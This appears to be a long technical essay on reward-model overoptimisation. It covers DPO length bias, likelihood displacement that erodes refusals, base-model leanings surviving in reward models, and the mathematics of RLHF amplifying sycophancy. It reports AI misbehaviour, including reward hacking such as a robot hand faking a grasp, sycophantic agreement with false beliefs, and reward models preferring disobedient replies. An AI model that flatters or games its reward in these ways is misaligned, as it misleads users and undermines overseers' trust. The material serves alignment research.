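If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The fraction is never negative, so the true reward would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the fall in true reward on replies outside the training distribution. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. They had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

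Human ratings also follow this curve. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser in 2020, raters liked its summaries more after it had moved slightly away from the base policy, but less after it had moved further.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Quality was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

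Aouad and colleagues asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of different replies are independent draws from a bell curve, so comparing two replies provides no information about a third. They prove that the average gain over the base policy can't exceed

spread × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and plenty of room to move, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. A developer who wants to push the policy further should allow K to grow roughly with the logarithm of M.

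They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the highest gold score from best-of-N sampling grew roughly with the square root of log M, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well. The formula describes where gains run out but doesn't explain why they turn into losses, since a reward model with no information about unfamiliar replies could give them all an average score. The losses occur because real reward models extrapolate wrongly.

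### How DPO overshoots on length

The experiment with bold headings in the previous section suggests that DPO can push a model beyond its training data, even though it doesn't use a reward model to score new replies during training. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found a similar overshoot in ordinary datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred replies were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens (words or parts of words) against 76 in the dialogues and 38 against 35 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's replies were about twice as long as those in the data, and harder optimisation made them even longer.

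They then examined the implicit reward, which is how much more probable DPO has made a reply. It had little or no relation to length among the replies in the dataset, but length accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation among replies that the trained model wrote. A test on held-out pairs would not have revealed the problem.

Length bias may not come only from raters' preference for longer replies. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length, and reports that correcting for this shortens replies by 10% to 40% while improving performance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

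### When training on two refusals teaches a model to comply

DPO can also move probability to replies that are not in the comparison pair. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected replies, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most.

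An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents each word by two features, the first of which is how negative the word is: (1, 1) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, 1) for "Yes". To favour "No" over "Never", training takes a step along the difference between their features, which is (−1, 0). Each word's score changes by the dot product of its features with that step. "No" loses 1 and "Never" loses 2, so the gap widens as intended. But "Yes" gains 1, because it is further from "Never" in the same direction as "No". Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, a word's gain in probability depends on how its features align with this difference.

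The "less is better" pattern from the hostility example, where a preference for the milder of two hostile replies could make a model courteous, also applies to refusals. A preference for the milder of two refusals can lead a model to comply with the request.

The effect was large in a more realistic test. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. For each request, they sampled two replies from the model and labelled refusal as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, and they used a separate reward model to choose the better one. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

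To find the pairs responsible, they devised a similarity score based on the model's internal activity. Add up the model's internal vectors over all the positions in the chosen reply to get C, and do the same for the rejected reply to get R. The score is then

C · R − C · C.

Training on pairs with high scores lowered the probability of the chosen reply the most, while the number of differing words did not predict the drop. Pairs in which both replies refused or both complied tended to have higher scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling.

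When the base model writes both replies, they are often similar. But Wang and colleagues found that models trained with DPO were safest when they wrote both replies themselves, so using one model for both doesn't always cause this failure. The results may differ because Razin and colleagues trained only on unsafe requests, and for most of these both replies were refusals.

### Tests on unfamiliar comparisons

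A more direct approach is to train a reward model on one kind of comparison and test it on another. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) includes 69 such tests, mainly for reward models based on LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. Many results were encouraging. A reward model trained to judge Python programs was 84% accurate on answers to questions about American history, and one trained on easy visual puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder puzzles.

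The reward models did much worse on other tests, which separated following instructions from things that usually go with it. In one set, the model was told not to do something but also that it would earn $100 for doing it. The reward models often preferred the disobedient reply. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones, and favoured replies that repeated common human misconceptions.

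Clymer and colleagues compared these judgments with a crude rule that always picks the reply the original language model finds more probable. The reward model matched the rule on 70% of test pairs and the correct label on only 66%. It seemed to favor characters common in internet text, such as a helpful person or one who would like $100. How often the more probable reply had also been the better one during training only weakly predicted which mistakes the reward model would share with the rule. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the reward model may instead pick up features common in internet text more easily. Larger models did better on the broad changes of subject but not on the tests designed to expose a particular misunderstanding.

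Three of the 69 tests are relevant to the hostile pool. In these, the reward model learned from pairs of poor replies and had to judge pairs of better ones. Clymer and colleagues chose a final set of 15 tests for variety and because ordinary training generalised badly on them. This set included the version with general instructions but not the versions with computer code and Reddit answers. Training on poor replies evidently carries over to judging better ones more in some settings than in others.

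These models are old and small by the standards of 2026, but reward models still pick up shortcuts from their datasets. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 copies of a reward model on overlapping parts of PRISM, and did the same for Community Alignment. Each comparison pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from the other five. For each pair, they calculated

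memorisation = average probability of the right choice when the pair was in the training data − average probability when it was not.

A high memorisation value means that the reward model gets the pair right only after seeing it, so the pair is an exception to the general rule the model has learned. In PRISM, which draws on many models, these were often pairs in which a usually popular model's reply had lost. The reward model had learned to recognise the popular models' style and predict that it would win. High-memorisation pairs also included some in which the winning reply was very short, sometimes a single word, or refused the request. On unfamiliar pairs, the reward model defaulted to preferring longer, more complex and more compliant replies.

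Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as overgeneralising, since people often do want longer and more compliant responses. The reward model would therefore underrate a short answer to a simple question or a justified refusal. The main experiments used a reward model with only one billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiments with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are correlations, and the estimates for individual pairs are rough because only five copies of the reward model judged each unseen pair.

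### Do raters' errors average out?

Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are likely to be. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, by Zack M. Davis, presents the two sides as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that neural networks tolerate a great deal of label noise. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any particular wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings should lead to disaster rather than a small loss of quality.

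In the digit result, if twenty random labels fall evenly across the ten digits, each digit gets two. The one correct label brings the right digit to three, and with enough data the network can learn which label is most common. Comparisons work the same way. If 90% of raters prefer reply A to reply B and a fifth of the labels then flip at random, A still wins 74% of the time, so the gap between the scores shrinks but A still scores higher.

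The usual answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that human raters make systematic, predictable errors. These don't cancel out. If most raters mistake confidence for knowledge, the wrong label is the most common one, and collecting more labels only reinforces that error in the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as though it was grasping a ball. More raters watching the same video would also have thought it was grasping the ball.

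Experiments with random label noise have had mixed results. Aouad and colleagues repeated their tests with noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the gold score still followed nearly the same pattern as the number of comparisons grew. Their noise mostly affected pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Tien and colleagues found that even random noise could be damaging. When simulated raters chose less reliably between close attempts, the learned reward was at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but the resulting robot performed far worse. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels on familiar behaviour, but further from it on the behaviour that the robots went on to adopt.

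That result points to a weakness in the comparison with handwritten digits. Training a policy is, in effect, a search for replies that the reward model overrates. A digit classifier is instead given digits like those it was trained on, without anyone searching for images it misreads.

A systematic error in a reward model need not ruin the policy trained on it. Gao and colleagues found that moderate optimisation against a flawed reward model still improved the policy. Their experiments could not test the effect of raters' own mistakes, because they treated the gold model's judgments as correct. Developers can also correct an error that they recognise, as Movva and colleagues did with the LMArena votes against refusals. A slant that neither the raters nor the developers notice would be much harder to correct.

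## Does a reward model keep the leanings of the language model it is built from?

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model's weights, and these starting weights partly determine how it scores replies unlike any in its training pairs. The reward model can therefore inherit a leaning from that language model even if an unrelated model wrote every reply in the ranked pool. Experiments show that reward models keep some of these leanings, although comparisons that bear directly on a trait can override them.

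### Replacing the output layer

Developers turn a language model into a reward model by replacing its final layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. For GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, the new layer has only about 4,000 weights, which start at random values. All the other weights come from the language model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of reward models on text, builds its reward model from a language model because the reward model "needs to understand language". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as still the most common design.

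A reward model probably has most of its concepts before it is trained on any comparisons, and the comparisons mainly attach values to them. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* proposes this but calls it an unsubstantiated hypothesis. The paper examines a reward model built from GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF, looking for internal features that change the score. Features for web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score, and features for telling the user "You're right" raised it. GPT-J must already have recognised web addresses, but the low value came from the dataset. A commenter counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected reply contained a web address, and 199 in which only the chosen one did.

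Other evidence supports this. For instance, Pukdee and colleagues built an accurate reward model from frozen Llama features, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores come from a few recognisable features.

Reward models also take on their language model's abilities. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several language models on the same mixture of comparisons, then had them pick the correct answer to mathematics problems from four options. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the reward model built from a 7B Qwen model was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 61.7% for one built from an 8B Llama model and 69.9% for one built from a 70B Llama model.

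The way a language model represents concepts may explain how a leaning can survive even though the new output layer starts at random. Suppose the output layer takes a weighted sum of two features, and the chosen replies in the training pairs exceed the rejected ones by (1, 0). Training adds some multiple of (1, 0) to the weights, so each word's score rises in proportion to its first feature. If one language model represents "love" as (0.9, 0.2) and "freedom" as (0.4, 0.7), "love" gains more than twice as much as "freedom". If another model swaps the two representations, the same training pairs raise the score of "freedom" more, even if they contain neither word.

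### Scoring the whole vocabulary

The "love" and "freedom" example comes from a study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the reward models built from Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built from Google's Gemma 2. Because they scored every possible one-token answer, the researchers didn't have to guess which ones might be revealing.

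The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, building one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "love" and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "freedom" and its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

Both reward models gave very low scores to ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that this came from the training comparisons rather than the language model, because such words probably appear mostly in rejected replies.

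They also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. This held in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. The effect looks like something left over from the language model's original training to predict likely words. After they allowed for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained in only two reward models for the "best" prompt but in eight for the "worst" prompt.

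The 2025 data leave the size of the language model's influence uncertain. On its own, the choice of language model accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. But when the researchers added developer, size and position on a benchmark to the regression, benchmark position had nearly all the explanatory power, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for the language model. Ten reward models are too few to separate the effects of language model and benchmark position well, because three of the four Gemma reward models were in the benchmark's top five and all six Llama ones were between tenth and twentieth place.

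### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, again four from Gemma and six from Llama. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To keep the computation manageable, they scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

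On questions asking for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions asking for the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that the models simply rank certain words higher regardless of the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were a little under half a standard deviation apart. If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a great deal. The ten highest-scoring tokens also included more communion words than agency words in both families. Gemma averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so Llama leans towards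 agency only in comparison with Gemma.

The other dictionary covers five moral themes. When asked for the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma ones did, and Gemma ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, so they may reflect how the models score those words whatever the question.

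### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited these leanings, the language models should show them too. Christian and colleagues measured how probable the smallest Gemma 2 model and a 3B Llama model each made 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared, including the reversal for the worst thing, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text.

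They also compared the language models over the whole vocabulary, by treating the difference between two models as a reward. DPO uses the fact that a policy and its base model together imply a reward function. The same algebra works for two models with no shared history. The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(Llama's probability of y / Gemma's probability of y),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In practice this formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write. If Gemma gives some stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and Llama one in a hundred million, the logarithm is 9.2, larger than for any realistic answer. So the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, g for Gemma and l for Llama:

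score = ½ × (g + l) × log(l / g).

The stray symbol now scores less than a ten-millionth. A word with a probability of 60% in Gemma and 10% in Llama scores −0.63. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and compared it with the original, and all ten words ranked highest.

When the researchers compared the 3B Llama model with the smallest Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens. A formatting symbol scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. They then compared Llama 3 models of one to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of two to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations, and the gap almost always grew with the size of either model. The split isn't perfect, since "Friend" was also among the tokens that the 3B Llama model favoured most.

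### Training reward models from different starting points

The ten public reward models differ in their training as well as in the language models they were built from, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the same small Llama and Gemma models and used identical data and settings for each. They saved a copy every 1,000 training steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as a response to the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

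Training on about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork brought the two reward models closer together. The gap between them was widest at the first saved copy and narrowed over the next few. The Gemma version raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered its score for "neighbors", while the Llama version raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and part of the gap remained.

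They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset it. A third reward model, built from a 3B Qwen model, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's did. Its gap didn't narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained even with the largest sample from Unified Feedback.

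Two public reward models from another team still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team kept the language model's original output layer alongside the new one and added a training term to preserve the model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its leanings. The result is more useful as a warning about that method than as an estimate of how much data ordinary training needs.

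These experiments provide limited evidence about harmful styles. The researchers' own reward models had only two or three billion parameters, and training updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may leave more of the language model intact. Almost all the tests used one-word answers, while real replies run to hundreds of tokens. The 2025 study found similar patterns in longer answers, but only up to about nine tokens.

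One-word answers are also unlike most replies in preference datasets, so a reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Inherited associations should matter most when it extrapolates, and the gap on ordinary replies could be much smaller. The studies show that a reward model can inherit a leaning, but a preference for "freedom" over "love" is harmless, and neither study tested a reward model built from a hostile or flattering language model.

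### When the dataset decides

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. They trained reward models from seven language models, mostly on upvoted Reddit replies. They then put a short statement such as "I am a woman." in front of a reply and measured how the reward model's preference changed.

A reward model built from Llama 2 7B and trained on replies to legal questions scored a reply beginning "I am a woman." above the identical reply without that sentence 98.8% of the time, and above the same reply beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse of two replies lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

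To find the source of these leanings, the researchers asked the original language models which of two replies was better, before any training on comparisons. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", and Falcon-7B the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all favoured "I am a woman." among the gender statements and generally favoured "I am black." among the racial ones.

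On Anthropic's dataset, whose replies come from a language model, the reward models instead preferred replies with no gender statement. The direction of the preference changed with the dataset but was much the same whichever language model the researchers started from, which is good evidence that the comparisons determined the direction.

The strength of the bias still depended on the starting model. The table shows results for the gender statements on the legal questions, for four reward models with nearly equal accuracy.

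| Built from | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Average win rate of the favoured version | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 79.4% | 86% | 6 points |
| GPT-J 6B | 79.5% | 92% | 14 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1% | 94% | 5 points |
| Flan-T5-Large | 79.5% | 98% | 11 points |

### How far do the two findings conflict?

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies asked different questions. Kumar and colleagues asked which way each reward model leaned, while Christian and colleagues asked how far apart the reward models were. The Llama and Gemma reward models also lean the same way, since both put more communion words than agency words in their top ten, but the reward models in the table are still some distance apart. Both studies found that training on the same comparisons brings different starting models closer together.

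They disagree about where a leaning mainly comes from, but each may be right about the trait it studied. Comparisons override a starting leaning faster when the paired replies differ more in that trait. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each training step near the best fit closes a share of the remaining gap proportional to the average squared difference between the replies. If training closes 90% of the gap for one trait, it closes only about 21% for an unrelated trait with a tenth of that average squared difference. People writing on Reddit often talk about themselves, and replies probably differ a good deal in how they do it, but few comparisons can have much bearing on whether freedom is greater than love.

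The gap can't simply be slow to close, because it levelled off early in the Skywork run instead of continuing to narrow. The two reward models may have settled at different points because their language models represent the words differently, as in the example with two features. If so, more of the same data might change little. Christian and colleagues have not established the mechanism.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) separates the influence of the base model from that of the comparison pairs in a simpler setting, where a language model that also reads images is frozen and only the output layer is trained. The frozen model determines what information the output layer can use, and the choice of comparison pairs determines the direction of the reward. Training usually changes the whole network, and the two influences are then less clearly separated.

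By this reasoning, if every ranked reply was condescending but only some contained insults, a reward model built from a hostile language model would be more likely to keep a tolerance for condescension than for insults.

### Do the leanings last in the trained policy?

Policies show a similar persistence. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the trade-off between honesty and kindness, which is closer to flattery than the choice between love and freedom is. In their test, someone asks what a speaker thought of a cake, the speaker's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options. The researchers then fitted a psychological model of polite speech to the choices. One of its parameters, φ, describes the balance that a speaker wants to appear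 to strike:

value of a remark = φ × informativeness + (1 − φ) × kindness.

A φ of 1 means caring only about being informative, and a φ of 0 means caring only about being kind. People whom experimenters asked to be informative had a φ of 0.49.

Murthy and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama policy on each of two datasets, using both DPO and PPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness and UltraFeedback to more weight on information, but Qwen generally kept a higher weight on information than Llama with either dataset.

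In one clear exception, PPO brought φ to about 0.7 in all four of its combinations, while φ stayed close to 1 for the Qwen policies trained with DPO. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which was built from a Llama model. This could have made the policies more alike, though the researchers didn't test it. They suggest that the two methods otherwise gave similar results partly because training was short and ArmoRM had learned from some of the same data.

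*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that language models also keep most of their cognitive biases, meaning errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people, when researchers fine-tune them on different example conversations. Some leanings are less durable. Example conversations caused most of the drift in political views that Bhatia and colleagues measured.

### Reward models related to the policy

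A developer worried about inheritance could build the reward model from an unrelated language model, but Malik and colleagues found that this may have a drawback. They used PPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine standard tests, which was 54.1 before training. They also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 replies. The table leaves out reward models that scored poorly on the benchmark, and two whose training data didn't match the prompts used in PPO.

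| Reward model built from | Benchmark accuracy | Policy's score after PPO | Score with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu models (nine) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared. The Llama reward models were better at judging replies and picking the best one, but training the policy against them barely improved it. Lighter KL penalties didn't remove the gap.

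All these models start from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a reward model from another family. Malik and colleagues left out other families because a reward model that splits text into different tokens is complicated to use with PPO. Their advice to match the reward model to the policy is also broader than their evidence, which comes from one policy and three mismatched reward models.

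If it does hold more widely, developers have a reason to choose a reward model closely related to the policy, but such a reward model is more likely to share the policy's faults. Malik and colleagues found a small sign of this when they compared how reward models ranked replies from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked the replies of its own language model, or of a close relative, somewhat higher than the other groups did. This lean is related to the preference for particular models' styles in *One Bias After Another*. It remained among reward models trained on the same data, so the training data alone can't explain it.

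## How does training against the reward model enlarge a small leaning?

A reward model that slightly prefers flattering replies can turn a policy that flatters occasionally into one that flatters most of the time. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, along with any trait those replies share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia, calculates the size of this effect. The paper defines sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief, but its mathematics applies to any trait that can be measured in a reply.

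### From reward to behaviour

In the formula for the optimal trained policy, each reply has a weight, w = exp(β × r), and Z is the average weight of the base model's replies. Let g be 1 for a reply with the trait and 0 for a reply without it, so that the average of g is the trait's share of the output. After training, the share is avg(g × w) / Z, where the average is still over the base model's replies. Subtracting the original share gives

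change = [avg(g × w) − avg(g) × avg(w)] / Z.

The part in square brackets is the definition of a covariance, so

change = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z.

The trait becomes more common if replies that have it tend to carry larger weights, and less common if they tend to carry smaller ones. The right-hand side depends only on the base model and the reward model, so a developer could estimate the change before any training by sampling the base model's replies and scoring them with the reward model.

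For a yes-or-no trait the result becomes simpler. Let p be the trait's original share, m₁ the average weight of replies with the trait, and m₀ the average weight of the others. Then

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁ / m₀. Suppose the two groups' rewards have the same distribution, except that replies with the trait score higher by a constant amount Δ. The odds are then multiplied by exp(βΔ):

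| Original share | βΔ = 1 | βΔ = 2 | βΔ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |

The damage depends only on the product of β, the strength of training against the reward model, and Δ, the size of the reward model's leaning, so a small leaning can do as much damage under strong training as a large one does under weak training.

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the base model nearly always or nearly never shows the trait. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected. There is some reason for caution in the second row, where a rare trait gains few percentage points at first but its odds grow by the same factor as a common trait's.

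### The average reply and the highest-scoring ones

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × mean reward gap,

where the mean reward gap is the average reward of replies with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. With p = 20% and β times the gap equal to 0.1, the share rises by about 1.6 percentage points. In this range a developer only needs to compare two averages.

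Harder optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring replies in each group, so it can increase hostility even when hostile replies score lower on average. Suppose every courteous reply scores 1. Of the hostile replies, 99% score 0, and the remaining 1% contain an exceptionally good answer and score 5. On average, hostile replies therefore score 0.95 less than courteous ones. If 20% of the base model's replies are hostile, training changes that share to 14% at β = 0.5, 19% at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2. A developer who checked after light training would have seen hostility falling. Shapira and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the direction of change can reverse as β grows.

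Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. The probability of selecting a reply is its base probability times N × U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher. The change in the trait's share is therefore

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

This describes the sampling exactly, except for ties, whereas PPO only approximates the optimal policy. The highest possible rates in the experiment with the word "AI" assume that every biased reply outscores every unbiased one. If 20% of replies are biased, the chance of selecting a biased one is then 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% with four draws and 97% with 16.

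If the trait is more weakly linked to the reward, its share of the selected replies can level off much lower. Suppose the biased replies are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking and make up 40% of that half. Their share of the selected replies is 38% with four draws and stays just under 40% however many more the developer adds. With many draws, the share depends on how common the trait is among the very highest-scoring replies.

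### When no available reply lacks the trait

The same formulas imply a limit on how much training can reduce a fault. Suppose the base model in the hostility example writes its four hostile replies equally often and never a courteous one, and the reward is minus the hostility. Raising β from 1 to 3 increases the share of the least hostile reply, which scores 5, from 70% to 95% and lowers average hostility to about 5.05. Raising β further can't bring the average below 5.

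Every reply is still hostile, as the formula for a yes-or-no trait predicts, because p × (1 − p) is zero when p = 100%. The trained policy now gives the mildest hostile replies available to it, although the reward model would have scored a courteous reply higher. So mild hostility after training doesn't prove that the reward model scores it above courtesy.

Real language models are less rigid than this because they give almost any text some tiny probability, but PPO still can't reinforce a courteous reply that the policy never generates during training.

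### How raters' bias reaches the reward

The mean reward gap has to come from somewhere, and comparisons can create it only through mixed pairs, in which one reply has the trait and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias as the average, over mixed pairs, of

log(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the chance that raters prefer the reply with the trait. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, each of these values equals a difference between two scores, so their average equals the mean reward gap.

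Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every mixed pair. The bias is then log 1.5, or about 0.41. The same bias raises a 20% rate of agreement to 27% at β = 1 and to about 65% at β = 5.

Agreeing replies can win most mixed pairs and still have a lower mean reward than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 0.1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 58.5% of mixed pairs, but the mean reward gap is −0.13 because the lopsided losses pull down the average. This may matter little in practice. In this example, agreement declines only if β is below about 0.06. Above that, training mostly discards the absurd replies and promotes the rest, and at β = 1 agreement rises from 20% to 29%.

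The Bradley-Terry model rarely fits raters perfectly, and the paper's example of a four-reply pool shows that the gap can then have the opposite sign to the raters' bias. A second theorem limits how badly this can go wrong. If all the actual and predicted preferences on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean reward gap ≥ bias − average error / (δ × (1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1, if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, the gap is guaranteed to be positive when the model's predictions are off by an average of 3 percentage points, but not when they are off by 4.

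Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the belief. They may also hold the belief themselves, which is more likely if the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters do, but they didn't test it. LMArena, where people judge answers to their own questions, would be an obvious place to test it. Balancing a dataset politically wouldn't remove the bias towards agreement, because a reward model can learn to agree with people on both sides of an issue.

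### Testing the prediction

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from an existing test of sycophancy. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the replies.

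The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts. Challenges to an earlier answer produced slightly more of these cases than suggestions did, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

This is a sizeable minority, but the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts. The figure is also uncertain, as the researchers partly acknowledge. An instruction to support the user probably makes replies warmer and more assured as well as more compliant, and the researchers didn't control for sentiment or length. A few prompts don't involve a false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. In one of the templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing wouldn't be a fault.

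The team then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a separate eight-billion-parameter Llama model. As N increased, agreement with the user rose where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. Some consistency was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies. But the gap was measured on staged replies from one model, and it still predicted how the natural replies of another would change. The Llama model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, though a single comparison can't show that the gap was the cause.

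### The smallest penalty that stops the growth

A developer could counter the effect by subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(−βλ), and training multiplies them by m₁ / m₀. The two cancel when

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀).

If this is negative, agreement would have declined without a penalty, so λ should be zero. In the example with a constant reward gap, λ equals Δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model does. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting replies but not the relative probabilities within each group, so the policy keeps whatever else it learned in training about good replies.

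The penalty only prevents a leaning from growing. A base model that endorses 20% of false beliefs will still endorse 20%, and if every reply is hostile, the penalty won't reduce the hostility. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper proposes one value for all prompts with a false belief. This holds average agreement steady but lets agreement rise on some prompts and fall on others.

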